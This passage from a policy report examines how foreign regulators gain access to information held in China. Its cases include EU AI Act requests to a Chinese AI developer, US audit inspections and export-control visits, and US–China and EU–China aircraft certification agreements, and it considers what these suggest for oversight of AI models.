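| Computing power and hardware | Article 36; the secrets law if a sensitive state facility did the training | Unclear |
| Results of safety tests | Article 36 | Unclear; more sensitive if the tests concern weapons or cyberattacks |
| Protection of the weights against theft | Article 36; possibly the secrets law | Unclear |

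The 2018 law should not apply, because the AI Act's fines are administrative and not criminal. The April 2026 regulation does not apply yet either, because the orders in the Nuctech and JD.com cases both concern the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. If the Ministry of Justice issued a similar order about the AI Act, the company could not answer the AI Office at all without an exemption, and its European lawyers and technical contractors would face the same ban. *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (Mei, 2026) treats the Nuctech order as a block on gathering data, which the AI Office would also be doing. The AI Office could lower the risk of such an order by keeping its questions narrow, since China complained in both cases about broad and unnecessary demands.

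The company would then apply for approval without knowing for certain which authority decides or how long it will take. Meanwhile the AI Office can send a second, binding request and fine the company if it does not reply. The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €200 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, or about 120 million yuan, which is 24 times the highest fine for breaking Article 36. But the Chinese authorities can also revoke the company's business licence, and a company with most of its customers in China would probably fear that more.

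Article 54 of the AI Act may offer a way to reduce the conflict. It requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for the AI Office. If the company sent its file to a representative in Dublin before anyone asked for it, the AI Office could obtain that copy, which is not stored in China. The company would have given the file to a private firm, not a foreign authority. But the purpose of the arrangement would be obvious to everyone involved, and Chinese officials could treat it as a way of evading Article 36. No published Chinese decision settles the point.

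The AI Office can also test an open-weight model without the company's help, by downloading the weights and running the model on its own computers. No Chinese authority has to approve that. The tests could show whether the model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but they could not reliably show what data it was trained on, how well the company protects its unreleased models, or what happened in the company's internal tests.

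An employee in Hangzhou could in theory supply some of that through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. But Article 36 binds individuals as well as companies, so sending files stored in China would be risky for the employee.

### What Chinese labs publish voluntarily

DeepSeek has published far more about its models than it told the Garante about its handling of data. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model gives the number of parameters (671 billion), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of words) and the computing time (about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips). The report explains the design in enough detail for other developers to copy parts of it, and the model's weights are free to download.

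DeepSeek seems to choose carefully what it publishes. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the American export controls of the time, so DeepSeek did not admit a breach by naming the chip. The report describes the training text only in general terms and does not list the sources, which are the subject of the EU's training summary and of many copyright disputes. Publishing a list of sources would mainly invite legal claims, whereas publishing a clever design attracts engineers and customers. American labs have similar reasons to be vague about their data, and most do not release the weights of their best models.

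| Subject | Published voluntarily | Given to a foreign regulator on request |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and design | Yes, in detail | Not needed |
| Computing power | Often, as a total | No known case |
| Sources of training data | In general terms | Italy asked and got no adequate answer |
| Recipients of users' data | Not adequately, before South Korea's inquiry | Explained to South Korea |
| Safety tests | Some results | No known case |
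| Security against theft, and internal incidents | Little | No known case |

Nobody can penalize a company for what it leaves out of a voluntary publication. But outsiders can check much of what it does publish by running the weights and comparing the model's performance with the paper's claims, which gives them better evidence than a private letter to a regulator would. They cannot check the training data or the computing bill this way.

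Foreigners have sometimes obtained more information by asking outside regulatory channels. When DeepSeek submitted its paper on the R1 model to the British journal Nature, the reviewers asked for more information. The company added details about the types of training data and the model's safety before Nature published the paper in September 2025. Although the reviewers could not fine DeepSeek, they could keep its paper out of the journal. Because the company published its answers, it did not have to decide whether Article 36 allowed it to give them.

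## American inspections that pass through a Chinese ministry

Article 36 allows for official channels, and China has let American agencies check facts on its territory through a Chinese authority under two arrangements. The US audit regulator examines the files of Chinese accounting firms, and American export control officers visit Chinese buyers of American goods. Neither arrangement concerns AI, but both have run long enough to show what China will allow and under what pressure.

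### The dispute over audit papers

About 200 Chinese companies, together worth some $1.3 trillion, traded on American stock exchanges in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Each must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. The auditor records its checks in work papers, which can include contracts, bank confirmations and notes of conversations with the company's staff.

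In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which reads samples of these papers to check whether auditors have done their job. It works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. The PCAOB inspects the accounting firm, not the listed company, but the papers also contain a good deal of information about the company.

By 2022 the PCAOB was doing this in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China had resisted for well over a decade. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules that restricted access on national security grounds. The rules required accounting firms to keep their papers in China. Foreign regulators had to either let Chinese regulators lead any on-site inspection or rely on the Chinese regulators' results. The United States did not accept the second option, which would have given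 it only indirect transparency.

China's revised securities law, in force since March 2020, bars foreign regulators from investigating directly in China and bars anyone from giving them documents about securities business without approval. The same article of the law also directs the CSRC to set up ways of cooperating across borders, a provision that the South China Morning Post's *China’s securities regulator signals willingness to work with US over audit inspections* describes as less well known.

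In 2013 the PCAOB signed a memorandum with the Chinese authorities that let it request papers for investigations of suspected misconduct, but not for routine inspections. The two sides began a trial inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB soon decided that China was not giving it enough access, and the talks stalled. The CSRC gave a more favourable account in CGTN's *China securities authority* (2020), saying that it had given the Americans papers on many listed companies and had been discussing joint inspections with them since 2019.

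### Luckin Coffee and the threat of delisting

A fraud at Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, turned a technical dispute into a political one. In January 2020 Muddy Waters, an American short seller that profits when share prices fall, circulated an anonymous report concluding that Luckin was inflating its sales. The report's investigators had filmed more than 11,000 hours of customer traffic and collected over 25,000 receipts. In April Luckin admitted that employees had invented about 2.2 billion yuan of sales.

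The PCAOB might not have caught Luckin's fraud. It inspects only a small sample of completed audits, and Luckin had been listed for less than a year. But the scandal gave American politicians a vivid example of what could go wrong when nobody could check a Chinese auditor. The Senate approved a bill to delist Chinese companies seven weeks after Luckin's admission, and it became law in December 2020 as the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act.

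The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor "completely" for three years in a row. In December 2021, the PCAOB made its first finding that authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were preventing complete inspections, so a ban could begin in 2024.

Flook (2021), in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*, summarized the reasons. Chinese officials insisted on reviewing audit papers before the Americans saw them, and on providing access only under a cooperative agreement. The PCAOB complained that China either would not conclude an agreement or would not carry it out. It did not object to agreements themselves. It had signed them with more than 20 other foreign authorities, some with similar legal requirements, and had still been able to do its inspections.

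### The protocol of August 2022

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance signed a new agreement, the Statement of Protocol, on 26 August 2022. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), published that day, lists three terms. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine. Its inspectors would see complete work papers and could keep information as needed. They could interview anyone involved in an audit.

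The two governments did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request, and they described it differently.

| Step | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the files | The PCAOB decides alone, without consulting China | Both sides plan inspections after "thorough communication and coordination" |
| Handing over papers | The PCAOB receives everything it asks for | The PCAOB gets the papers through the Chinese regulator |
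| Sensitive data | Inspectors see complete papers, some on a "view only" basis | Chinese officials give personal and certain other data "proper treatment" |
| Interviews | The PCAOB has direct access to staff | Chinese officials take part and assist |

The Congressional Research Service worried that, under China's version, Chinese authorities could influence which companies were inspected, slow the inspections or withhold anything they labelled a state secret.

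The PCAOB picked two accounting firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (December 2022), neither the firms nor the Chinese authorities knew of the choice until after the protocol was signed. The PCAOB deliberately chose kinds of audits that China had previously refused to let it inspect, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries.

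The PCAOB started with five audits and added three more during the work, choosing one of them after a firm provided new information on the first day. This is good evidence that the PCAOB controlled the selection, because neither the firm nor Chinese officials could have prepared the file for that audit far in advance.

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks, from September to November, and read thousands of pages. They also asked for copies to take away, one batch halfway through and another at the end, and the Chinese authorities delivered both on time.

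According to the CSRC's account in Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question* (2022), the papers passed through the Chinese regulator. Chinese officials could therefore have read them before the American inspectors did, as China had demanded in 2021. The PCAOB reported that nothing was missing or blacked out, but it did not say whether Chinese officials had read the papers first.

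Under the view-only procedure, an inspector can read certain sensitive information but cannot take a copy. This may explain how the PCAOB could report seeing complete papers while the CSRC reported giving personal data special treatment. For example, an inspector in Hong Kong might see a bank customer's identity number that was left out of the copy sent to Washington. Without the text of the protocol, outsiders cannot confirm that the inspections worked this way.

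The PCAOB gave the CSRC a list of witnesses on 22 August, four days before the signing. The CSRC arranged for them to appear, and the PCAOB finished taking their testimony on 11 November, as planned. The CSRC says that Chinese officials took part. An accountant may well be more guarded in front of an official from the agency that regulates their employer, though neither side reported any trouble.

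On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its earlier finding against China, which stopped the countdown to a trading ban. In a statement reproduced by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said China had complied with the protocol "at least in 2022". The same month, Congress shortened the countdown from three years to two.

### What the inspectors found

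In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits it inspected and in three of the four from PwC Hong Kong. In these cases the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts, though the accounts themselves may still have been accurate.

Seven out of eight is a poor result, but the PCAOB had sought out risky and complex audits, so the rate is weak evidence about Chinese audits in general. The PCAOB also said the findings resembled those of first inspections in other countries. The eight audits were a small sample of the two firms' work. Sun (2023) reports that the two firms audited 40 per cent, by market value, of the American-listed companies with mainland or Hong Kong auditors. The PCAOB expected to have inspected firms covering 99 per cent by the end of 2023.

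Regulators in mainland China and Hong Kong already supervised these firms. If the Americans had accepted China's 2009 offer to rely on Chinese results, they could not have known whether those regulators had noticed the same gaps. The Americans' own access also led to penalties. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million after employees had cheated on internal training tests.

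### The position in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB must reconsider China's cooperation at least once a year. As of December 2025, it had no finding in force against any country, according to its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*.

In a July 2025 letter published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025), Scott and Representative John Moolenaar told the SEC that the inspection deal lets the Chinese government control access to auditors and withhold some kinds of information. The letter gives no example of a file that the PCAOB requested and did not get. Their stronger argument is that Chinese law treats some facts about military ties and state ownership as secrets, so a company may leave them out of what it tells investors. An inspector who sees every audit paper would not necessarily find them.

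SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators in February 2026 that newly appointed PCAOB members would look at whether access was "robust". Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, reported that the new members would examine suspicions that China was gaming the deal.

In October the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit by a head of the agency. Logothetis watched inspectors work in Shanghai and met the CSRC's chair and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The location matters because China kept the inspectors in Hong Kong in 2022, which the Congressional Research Service saw as a way to hold them at a distance. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side again said it would not lower its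 standards in China. The PCAOB had not announced a new finding against China by then.

### Visits to buyers of American goods

The US Department of Commerce also has to check facts in China, because its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of "dual-use" goods. These are civilian products that also have military uses, such as some lasers, machine tools and chips. BIS may license a sale on condition that a particular buyer uses the goods for a particular purpose. It can send an officer before granting the licence to check whether the buyer is genuine, and after delivery to check whether the goods are where they should be.

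In April 2004 the department and MOFCOM exchanged letters on how such visits would work in China. The exchange, known as the End-Use Visit Understanding, gives MOFCOM a role throughout the process. Suppose a university in Wuhan wants to buy a $200,000 American laser that needs a licence.

1. The university obtains a statement from MOFCOM that sets out who will use the laser and for what. American rules require this for most licensed goods worth more than $50,000.
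2. BIS grants the licence and the laser arrives.
3. BIS decides to check on it and asks MOFCOM for a visit.
4. MOFCOM contacts the university and arranges a date.
5. An American export control officer goes to the laboratory with MOFCOM officials, looks at the laser and questions the people who use it.

The officer sees the laser, which is better evidence than a letter. But the university knows the visit is coming, and the officer goes only to the agreed address. Such a visit may be good enough for a large machine that is hard to move. It would be less convincing for AI chips, which a dishonest buyer could bring back for the day. The officer also learns nothing about goods smuggled in without a licence.

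The biggest weakness was that MOFCOM could delay a visit indefinitely without formally refusing it. BIS could respond by putting the buyer on its Unverified List, which covers organizations whose identity or use of American goods it cannot confirm. Companies on the list face extra paperwork and lose some licensing exemptions. BIS listed 33 Chinese organizations in February 2022. China's pandemic travel restrictions explain part of the backlog, but American officials also blamed the Chinese government for failing to schedule visits.

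### The October 2022 rule

On 7 October 2022, the day it announced sweeping controls on chip exports to China, BIS published a rule under which a foreign government's persistent failure to cooperate with checks could put a company on the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send American goods to a company on that list, and BIS often refuses to grant one. Under an accompanying memorandum, if a government prevented a check for 60 days after BIS requested it, BIS would start the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, BIS would start the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

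If the request to inspect the laser in Wuhan were made on 1 March, the university could be added to the Unverified List from 30 April and the Entity List from 29 June. MOFCOM's delay would hurt the university even if it had done nothing wrong and wanted the visit to go ahead, so the university would have a strong reason to press MOFCOM for a date.

BIS put 31 more Chinese organizations on the Unverified List the same day, including the memory chip maker YMTC. Cooperation then improved quickly. In mid-December BIS removed more than two dozen Chinese organizations from the list because it had been able to check them. In August 2023 it removed another 27, shortly before the US commerce secretary visited Beijing. But that December it added 13 Chinese companies that it could not verify.

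A completed visit did not protect a company from other restrictions. BIS moved YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022 because it saw a risk that YMTC would supply other blacklisted Chinese firms. Companies have less reason to let inspectors in if they may lose their suppliers anyway.

BIS publishes the names it adds to and removes from its lists, but not what its officers see on individual visits. Other governments can infer little from a removal except that BIS was satisfied.

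| | Audit inspections | End-use visits |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information? | The PCAOB, which can pass it to the SEC | BIS |
| What does it cover? | How an accounting firm checked a company's accounts | Whether a buyer is genuine and where particular goods are |
| Who can check it? | American inspectors, who choose the files and read them | An American officer, escorted by MOFCOM |
| What happens if someone withholds it? | A trading ban after two years of obstruction | Trade restrictions on the buyer, beginning after 60 days |

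### Did access depend on a penalty?

American officials say that China allowed the inspections because the consequences of refusing had become more serious. The PCAOB says the 2020 act gave it the leverage it needed, and the Congressional Research Service judged that the act "likely prompted" the protocol.

The timing supports them. From 2002 to 2020, the PCAOB tried negotiation, a memorandum and a trial inspection without getting full access. In December 2021 it started the countdown to a ban. In April 2022 the CSRC began handing over documents for new American investigations and proposed changes to its confidentiality rules. The protocol followed in August 2022, while Congress was considering a bill to bring the ban forward to 2023. The final version of the confidentiality rules, in force since March 2023, dropped the requirement that Chinese regulators lead inspections.

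China had made offers before the act passed. In June 2020 the CSRC's chair, Yi Huiman, insisted that China had never been an obstacle and proposed joint inspections, according to Caixin Global's *China Was Never an Obstacle to US Getting Audit Working Papers* (2020). But the Senate had already approved the bill, so the offer may have been a response to it. The offer also fell well short of what China accepted in 2022, because joint inspections would not have guaranteed that the Americans could choose the files alone.

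The rival explanation is that China agreed because its own agency, the CSRC, kept a formal role. On this account, Beijing could not tolerate a foreign official giving orders to a Chinese company on Chinese soil. Once the papers and witnesses reached the Americans through the CSRC, the Chinese government could describe the inspections as cooperation between equals. The CSRC did so, saying the outcome proved the value of "a regulatory cooperation mechanism".

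A formal role for Chinese authorities was not enough by itself to secure inspections, though. The PCAOB had been willing for years to work through foreign regulators, and had done so elsewhere, but China did not agree to terms the PCAOB could accept. The end-use visits show this more clearly. MOFCOM had arranged and escorted them since 2004. In October 2022 the penalty for delay changed while MOFCOM's role stayed the same, and visits picked up within weeks.

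The end of China's pandemic restrictions could also explain that recovery. But China only began lifting them in earnest in December 2022, and BIS had completed more than two dozen checks by the middle of that month. The penalty was not entirely new, either. BIS removed a subsidiary of the drug manufacturer WuXi Biologics from the Unverified List on the day it announced the October policy, so China had allowed at least one visit when the list was the only threat.

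After the European Commission demanded data from Nuctech without going through a Chinese intermediary, China's Ministry of Justice forbade anyone to help with such inquiries. This dispute differs from the one over American inspections in other ways too, since China regarded the European investigation as hostile to its industry, while American stock exchanges were useful to Chinese companies. Still, the contrast suggests that a penalty gives Beijing a reason to agree and an intermediary makes agreeing acceptable. I think the penalty matters more, because the intermediary was on offer for years before China accepted.

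The kind of penalty also matters. Both American threats would have denied Chinese companies something they wanted, and both would have ended if China cooperated. A foreign government whose market matters little to Chinese companies could not easily copy this. Such threats also become less effective if companies can do without the benefit, and the Congressional Research Service noted that China was already steering its companies towards domestic stock exchanges.

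### Secrets of military value

China gave up less in these arrangements than "complete" access suggests. When the CSRC signed the protocol, it said that audit papers generally do not contain state secrets, according to CFO Brew's *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits* (2022). If so, China could let American inspectors see the papers without deciding how to handle any that did contain state secrets.

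China could also put sensitive companies beyond the Americans' reach by having them delist. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited the cost and burden of the listing, and it is not known whether the government told them to leave. Once a company's American reporting duties end, the PCAOB has no reason to inspect its later audits. The PCAOB did look at some large state-owned companies in 2022, although the Congressional Research Service noted in September of that year that the first batch included none managed by the central government.

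The question also rarely comes up in end-use visits, because they concern American goods that the buyer has declared to be for civilian use, at an address it has given to MOFCOM. An openly military buyer would probably not have got the licence, so an American officer seldom has reason to ask to see inside a weapons laboratory.

Some information about AI resembles what China has already let American inspectors see. A record of which auditor tested a model, when and by what method is much like an audit paper, and a count of licensed chips in a commercial data centre is much like an end-use visit. Results from testing whether a model can break into power networks are different, because they could reveal tools the Chinese military might use as well as the company's safety problems. Neither arrangement is evidence that China would let a foreign inspector read such results, even with a Chinese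 official in the room.

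## Aircraft certificates: recognition in practice

American audit inspectors and export control officers examined Chinese files and laboratories in person. Aviation authorities repeat less of each other's work. China has agreements with the United States and the EU under which each side accepts some of the other's certificates for aircraft and parts.

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the authority of the country where it was designed must certify the design. This authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU, and the Civil Aviation Administration in China, which is separate from the country's internet regulator. If a foreign airline wants to fly the aircraft, the authority in that airline's country must also approve the design, a step called validation. Recognition determines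 how much of the first authority's work the second one repeats.

### The agreements

The United States and China signed an airworthiness agreement in 1991 and detailed procedures in 1995. A broader agreement followed on 20 October 2005, but it did not itself oblige either side to accept the other's findings. Under Article III of the FAA's *Agreement for Promotion of Aviation Safety*, the two authorities first had to assess each other's standards and systems. They would write procedures for accepting each other's findings only if they agreed that the two systems were "sufficiently equivalent or compatible".

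For airworthiness, the new procedures took another 12 years. When they appeared, Lynch (2017), in *U.S., China Take Step Forward in Cert Cooperation*, described them as following through on the 2005 commitment. FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017) gives the full text. If the Chinese authority finds that a product meets American rules, the finding counts as if the FAA had made it, and the reverse is also true. There are three routes to approval:

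- **Acceptance.** The second authority relies on the first one's approval, and nobody has to apply.
- **Streamlined validation.** The second authority issues its own approval within 35 working days, without a technical review.
- **Technical validation.** The second authority studies the design and decides what to examine.

The EU and China agreed on a text in September 2017 and signed it on 20 May 2019, according to European Sources Online's *Agreement on civil aviation safety between the European Union and China*. It took effect in September 2020. Aerospace Testing International reported that the two authorities then held their first joint oversight meeting and adopted the technical procedures. EASA's *Workshop on the BASA EU-China and the related TIP* (2020) lists three routes much like the American ones.

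### One part: a seat belt

Suppose a company in Xi'an wants to sell seat belts to an American airline. The FAA publishes minimum performance standards for many kinds of equipment, and the belts have to meet the one for seat belts.

1. The Chinese authority approves the belt against the latest version of the American standard.
2. The company gives the Chinese authority its application. This includes documents on the belt's performance, installation and maintenance, the company's own statement that it meets the standard, and evidence that someone will import it.
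3. The Chinese authority adds a statement that the belt has been "examined, tested, and found to meet" the standard, and sends everything to the FAA.
4. The FAA asks for anything missing within 30 working days, reviews the documents and issues a letter approving the design.

The FAA accepts the Chinese test result and does not have to test the belt again. It can ask for other technical data if both authorities agree that it needs them. If the Chinese authority has little experience with a standard, it must tell the FAA, which may then do its own evaluation. The letter does not authorize installation of the belt, which needs separate approval.

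China accepts an American replacement part for a Boeing without even an application, because the FAA is responsible for the aircraft's design as well as the part. Under the 2017 procedures, China automatically accepts an American part for an aircraft designed elsewhere, such as an Airbus, only in certain cases, for example if the part's failure would have little or no effect on safety. MARPA (2017), an American association of parts makers, explained that the older procedures had generally let its members sell any FAA-approved replacement part for use on Chinese aircraft.

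Recognition is not always symmetrical either. The EU's agreement leaves out Chinese approvals of replacement parts altogether.

### One whole aircraft

A new Chinese airliner would face a much closer review by the FAA. The application again goes through the Chinese authority and contains a list of drawings, the manuals, weight data and a checklist of how the aircraft meets each requirement. The Chinese authority also sends papers on important safety questions it had to settle during its own certification, so the FAA learns where its counterpart saw difficulties.

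An FAA team then writes a work plan setting out what it will examine and how closely. For most requirements it relies on the Chinese authority's findings, and for the others it can read test reports or take part in the tests. American pilots would normally fly the aircraft. FAA staff must also approve the plans for noise and emissions tests and then attend those tests. Finally, the Chinese authority certifies that the aircraft meets American rules, and the FAA issues its own certificate.

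The FAA has less freedom when it reviews a later version of the same aircraft. It must justify each item against a list of safety topics, such as new uses of technology or exemptions from the rules, and its managers must approve the plan.

After approval, the Chinese authority must tell the FAA about known dangers and how to correct them, and must do so immediately in an emergency. The FAA can ask for defect reports and, to resolve a safety concern, for design data and the findings behind the original certificate. Neither authority may share a company's confidential data outside its own staff without written consent.

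| | Seat belt | New airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information? | The FAA, through the Chinese authority | The FAA, mostly through the Chinese authority |
| What does it cover? | Performance, installation and maintenance; any exceptions to the standard | The whole design, the evidence for its safety and later defects |
| Who can check it? | The Chinese authority; the FAA reviews the documents | The Chinese authority for most requirements; the FAA for those it selects |
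| What happens if someone withholds it? | No American approval | No American approval; after approval, the FAA can ground the aircraft |

The Chinese authority acts as an intermediary, much as the securities regulator does in audit inspections. The FAA may discuss technical questions directly with the manufacturer if the Chinese authority knows and consents. After an accident, the FAA can go straight to the manufacturer if it cannot reach its contact in the Chinese authority.

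### What had to come first

Shared international rules made these agreements possible. The Chicago Convention of 1944 and its annex on airworthiness make one state responsible for the safety of each design, including problems that appear in service. China's regulations follow the American ones closely enough to use many of the same part numbers. Part 25, for example, covers large airliners in both countries.

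The authorities also had to examine each other, and must keep doing so. Under the 2017 procedures, they check samples of past approvals on paper, visit if the results suggest a need, and sample each other's oversight of factories. The FAA also keeps a list, described in *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building*, of subjects on which it wants more evidence of the Chinese authority's competence. To add a subject, the FAA needs evidence of repeated gaps in the Chinese authority's work. To have one removed, the Chinese authority must show that the FAA has rarely found such gaps. The FAA can therefore trust the Chinese authority on one subject and recheck its work on another.

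The EU has similar safeguards. The Council of the European Union's *Agreement on Civil Aviation Safety* (2018) lets each side's agency take part in the other's internal quality checks. Each side must also help the other's inspectors gain "unimpeded access" to the companies it regulates. Chinese holders of production certificates must appear on a list kept by EASA (EASA, 2021).

China's promise of access in the aviation agreement contrasts sharply with its order against helping EU investigators in the Nuctech case. The agreement gave both sides the same rights and set out the inspectors' purpose for companies in advance. But the exchange of safety information is still subject to each side's laws, so China can still withhold secrets.

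The American procedures also penalize countries that refuse access. A manufacturer may not use a supplier in a country that denies the manufacturer's aviation authority unimpeded access to the supplier's factory. When a government keeps inspectors out, its own companies therefore lose orders.

Finally, each side can stop accepting the other's certificates. Either can leave the US–China agreement with 60 days' notice. Under the EU–China agreement, either side can suspend acceptance if the other fails to meet its obligations, after consultations and 30 days' notice. If either suspects a danger, it can act at once and explain why in writing within 15 working days. Certificates issued before a suspension remain valid, which limits the disruption and makes the threat of suspension more believable.

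### China and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. On 11 March, China's aviation authority ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the aircraft, citing similarities between the crashes. The same day, the FAA told other authorities that it still considered the MAX airworthy. EASA grounded it on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

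China had approved the MAX after the FAA certified it, but the 2017 procedures left China free to act before the FAA did. They give the state where an aircraft is registered the final decision on what to do with it. They also allow for the two authorities to disagree about whether an aircraft is unsafe. An authority that wants to act alone should consult the other but does not need its agreement.

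The crashes also showed that a foreign authority relying on the FAA's findings could not learn from them what the FAA had missed. Flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the nose of both aircraft down. An international review that the FAA convened in 2019, with China among the participants, found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents it gave the FAA. A government that relied on the CAC's review of a chatbot could likewise miss whatever the CAC had missed.

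The FAA cleared the redesigned MAX to fly in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021. China's authority was still raising safety concerns that March. After a test flight in China in August, it approved the design changes in December 2021, more than a year after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

Safety may not explain the whole delay. The two governments were in a trade dispute, and the pandemic had left Chinese airlines with little need for more aircraft. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. If the authorities disagree about a validation, they can refer the dispute to their senior officials, but the procedures provide no independent arbitrator to decide whether an objection is really technical.

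### Europe and the C919

The C919, made by the state-owned company Comac, is China's competitor to the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. China certified it in September 2022, and Chinese airlines have flown it since 2023, but the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, had not certified it as of late 2026.

EASA has tested the C919 itself as well as reading the Chinese file. It confirmed in January 2026 that it had flown the aircraft in Shanghai, according to NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026). By July the flights were nearly finished. According to two unnamed sources in Chen's *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (2026), European pilots found no major hardware risks after pushing the aircraft "to extremes", including deliberate spins and stalls. The sources also warned that certification was not imminent. Flight tests are part of the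 third of EASA's four steps, and the fourth is the final technical review and decision.

EASA may also be able to use evidence from the aircraft's service in China. The first C919s were due for deep maintenance in June. In *China’s first C919s get critical ‘C-checks’ as European regulators watch*, Chen (2026) expected this work to give foreign inspectors data on durability.

EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, said in April 2025 that certification would take three to six years, which would put it between 2028 and 2031. *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026), the most recent assessment, is consistent with that. The consultancy Tianlux published it on 20 November 2026, and it still called Western validation "a multi-year process".

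China appears to have tried to speed this up. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that China had seemed to hold up deliveries of new Airbus aircraft to put pressure on European regulators. Reuters' *Airbus delivered 81 jets in May after China logjam eases* (2026), citing a French newspaper, put the number of delayed aircraft at about 20. Airbus called the cause an "administrative topic" and said in April that it had been resolved. Airbus's finance chief said the delay was the main reason for an inventory build-up of about $5.8 billion in the first quarter, according to The Standard's *China stalls Airbus approvals to pressure Europe on homegrown Chinese jets*. EASA said only that its work was progressing with the full cooperation of Comac and the Chinese authorities.

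If the anonymous accounts are right, China used one approval as leverage to try to obtain another. It has not obtained the certificate so far, and the aircraft have since begun to leave Airbus's storage. But the episode shows how governments can use recognition as leverage when each side's manufacturers need the other's approval.

An agreement gives an aircraft a route to approval but does not guarantee that it will be approved. Europe has been slow to certify the C919, but there is little evidence that the delay is meant to protect Airbus. EASA had little experience of validating large Chinese airliners, and a first review is meant to be thorough. There was also little demand from European customers. In 2024 EASA's head said that no European airline had asked the agency to hurry so that it could order the C919 (Fortune, 2024). Fortune also noted that a smaller Comac jet, the ARJ21, had been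 in service since 2016 without FAA certification.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

Aviation authorities now exchange detailed technical information that a foreign government would have trouble getting from a Chinese AI company. They began doing so only after examining each other's work, and each still decides for itself whether an aircraft is safe. A similar arrangement for AI would lack several of the conditions that helped in aviation.

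Aviation authorities largely agree on how to test an aircraft. European test pilots who stall a C919 can compare the results with a published specification that Chinese engineers know in advance. But neither China's standard for generative AI nor any international standard sets a threshold for a model's ability to assist a cyberattack. Two governments could start with one narrow test, like the one in the seat belt standard, but they would first have to agree that it measures the right thing.

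**AI models change much faster than aircraft.** More than four years after China certified the C919, Europe was still reviewing it. An AI company might replace its leading model several times in that period. Aviation rules also separate minor changes from major ones, partly by their effect on properties such as weight and structural strength, and authorities can accept many changes automatically. AI has no agreed equivalent. Because retraining can remove a model's refusals, a change that looks minor to the developer could be important to a safety regulator.

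Comac has a strong commercial reason to let foreign inspectors in. An executive at Malaysia Aviation Group said Western certification would increase the C919's opportunities (Chen, 2026, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*). Comac can still sell some aircraft without it. By November 2026, its jets were flying to 12 countries outside mainland China, and airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam operated nine jets of its smaller model. But according to Wu, whether such exports can grow depends partly on regulatory acceptance.

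A Chinese AI developer can reach foreign users without a foreign certificate by publishing its model's weights. It would therefore gain much less than an aircraft maker from a safety inspection, unless a large market required one. The EU's AI Act creates some pressure of this kind, but it doesn't require an aircraft-style certificate before a developer releases a general-purpose model.

Secrecy is also easier to manage in civil aviation. An airliner contains trade secrets, which the agreements protect by restricting who may see them. But regulators mainly need to know whether the aircraft flies safely, and that information is of little use to a foreign military. The results of cyberattack tests on an AI model are more sensitive, and a promise of commercial confidentiality would not reassure a government that regards the inspecting state as a military rival.

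## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The 2017 US–China aviation procedures require the two countries' authorities to warn each other about known dangers in an aircraft. The nearest equivalent for AI is a channel for alerting each other to incidents, which the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026. Each government's official text covers both the channel and the accompanying dialogue in three sentences.

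### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to see the talks as part of a wider effort to steady relations, while the United States treated them as a specialized way to manage risk.

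The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries when the Asia Society wrote.

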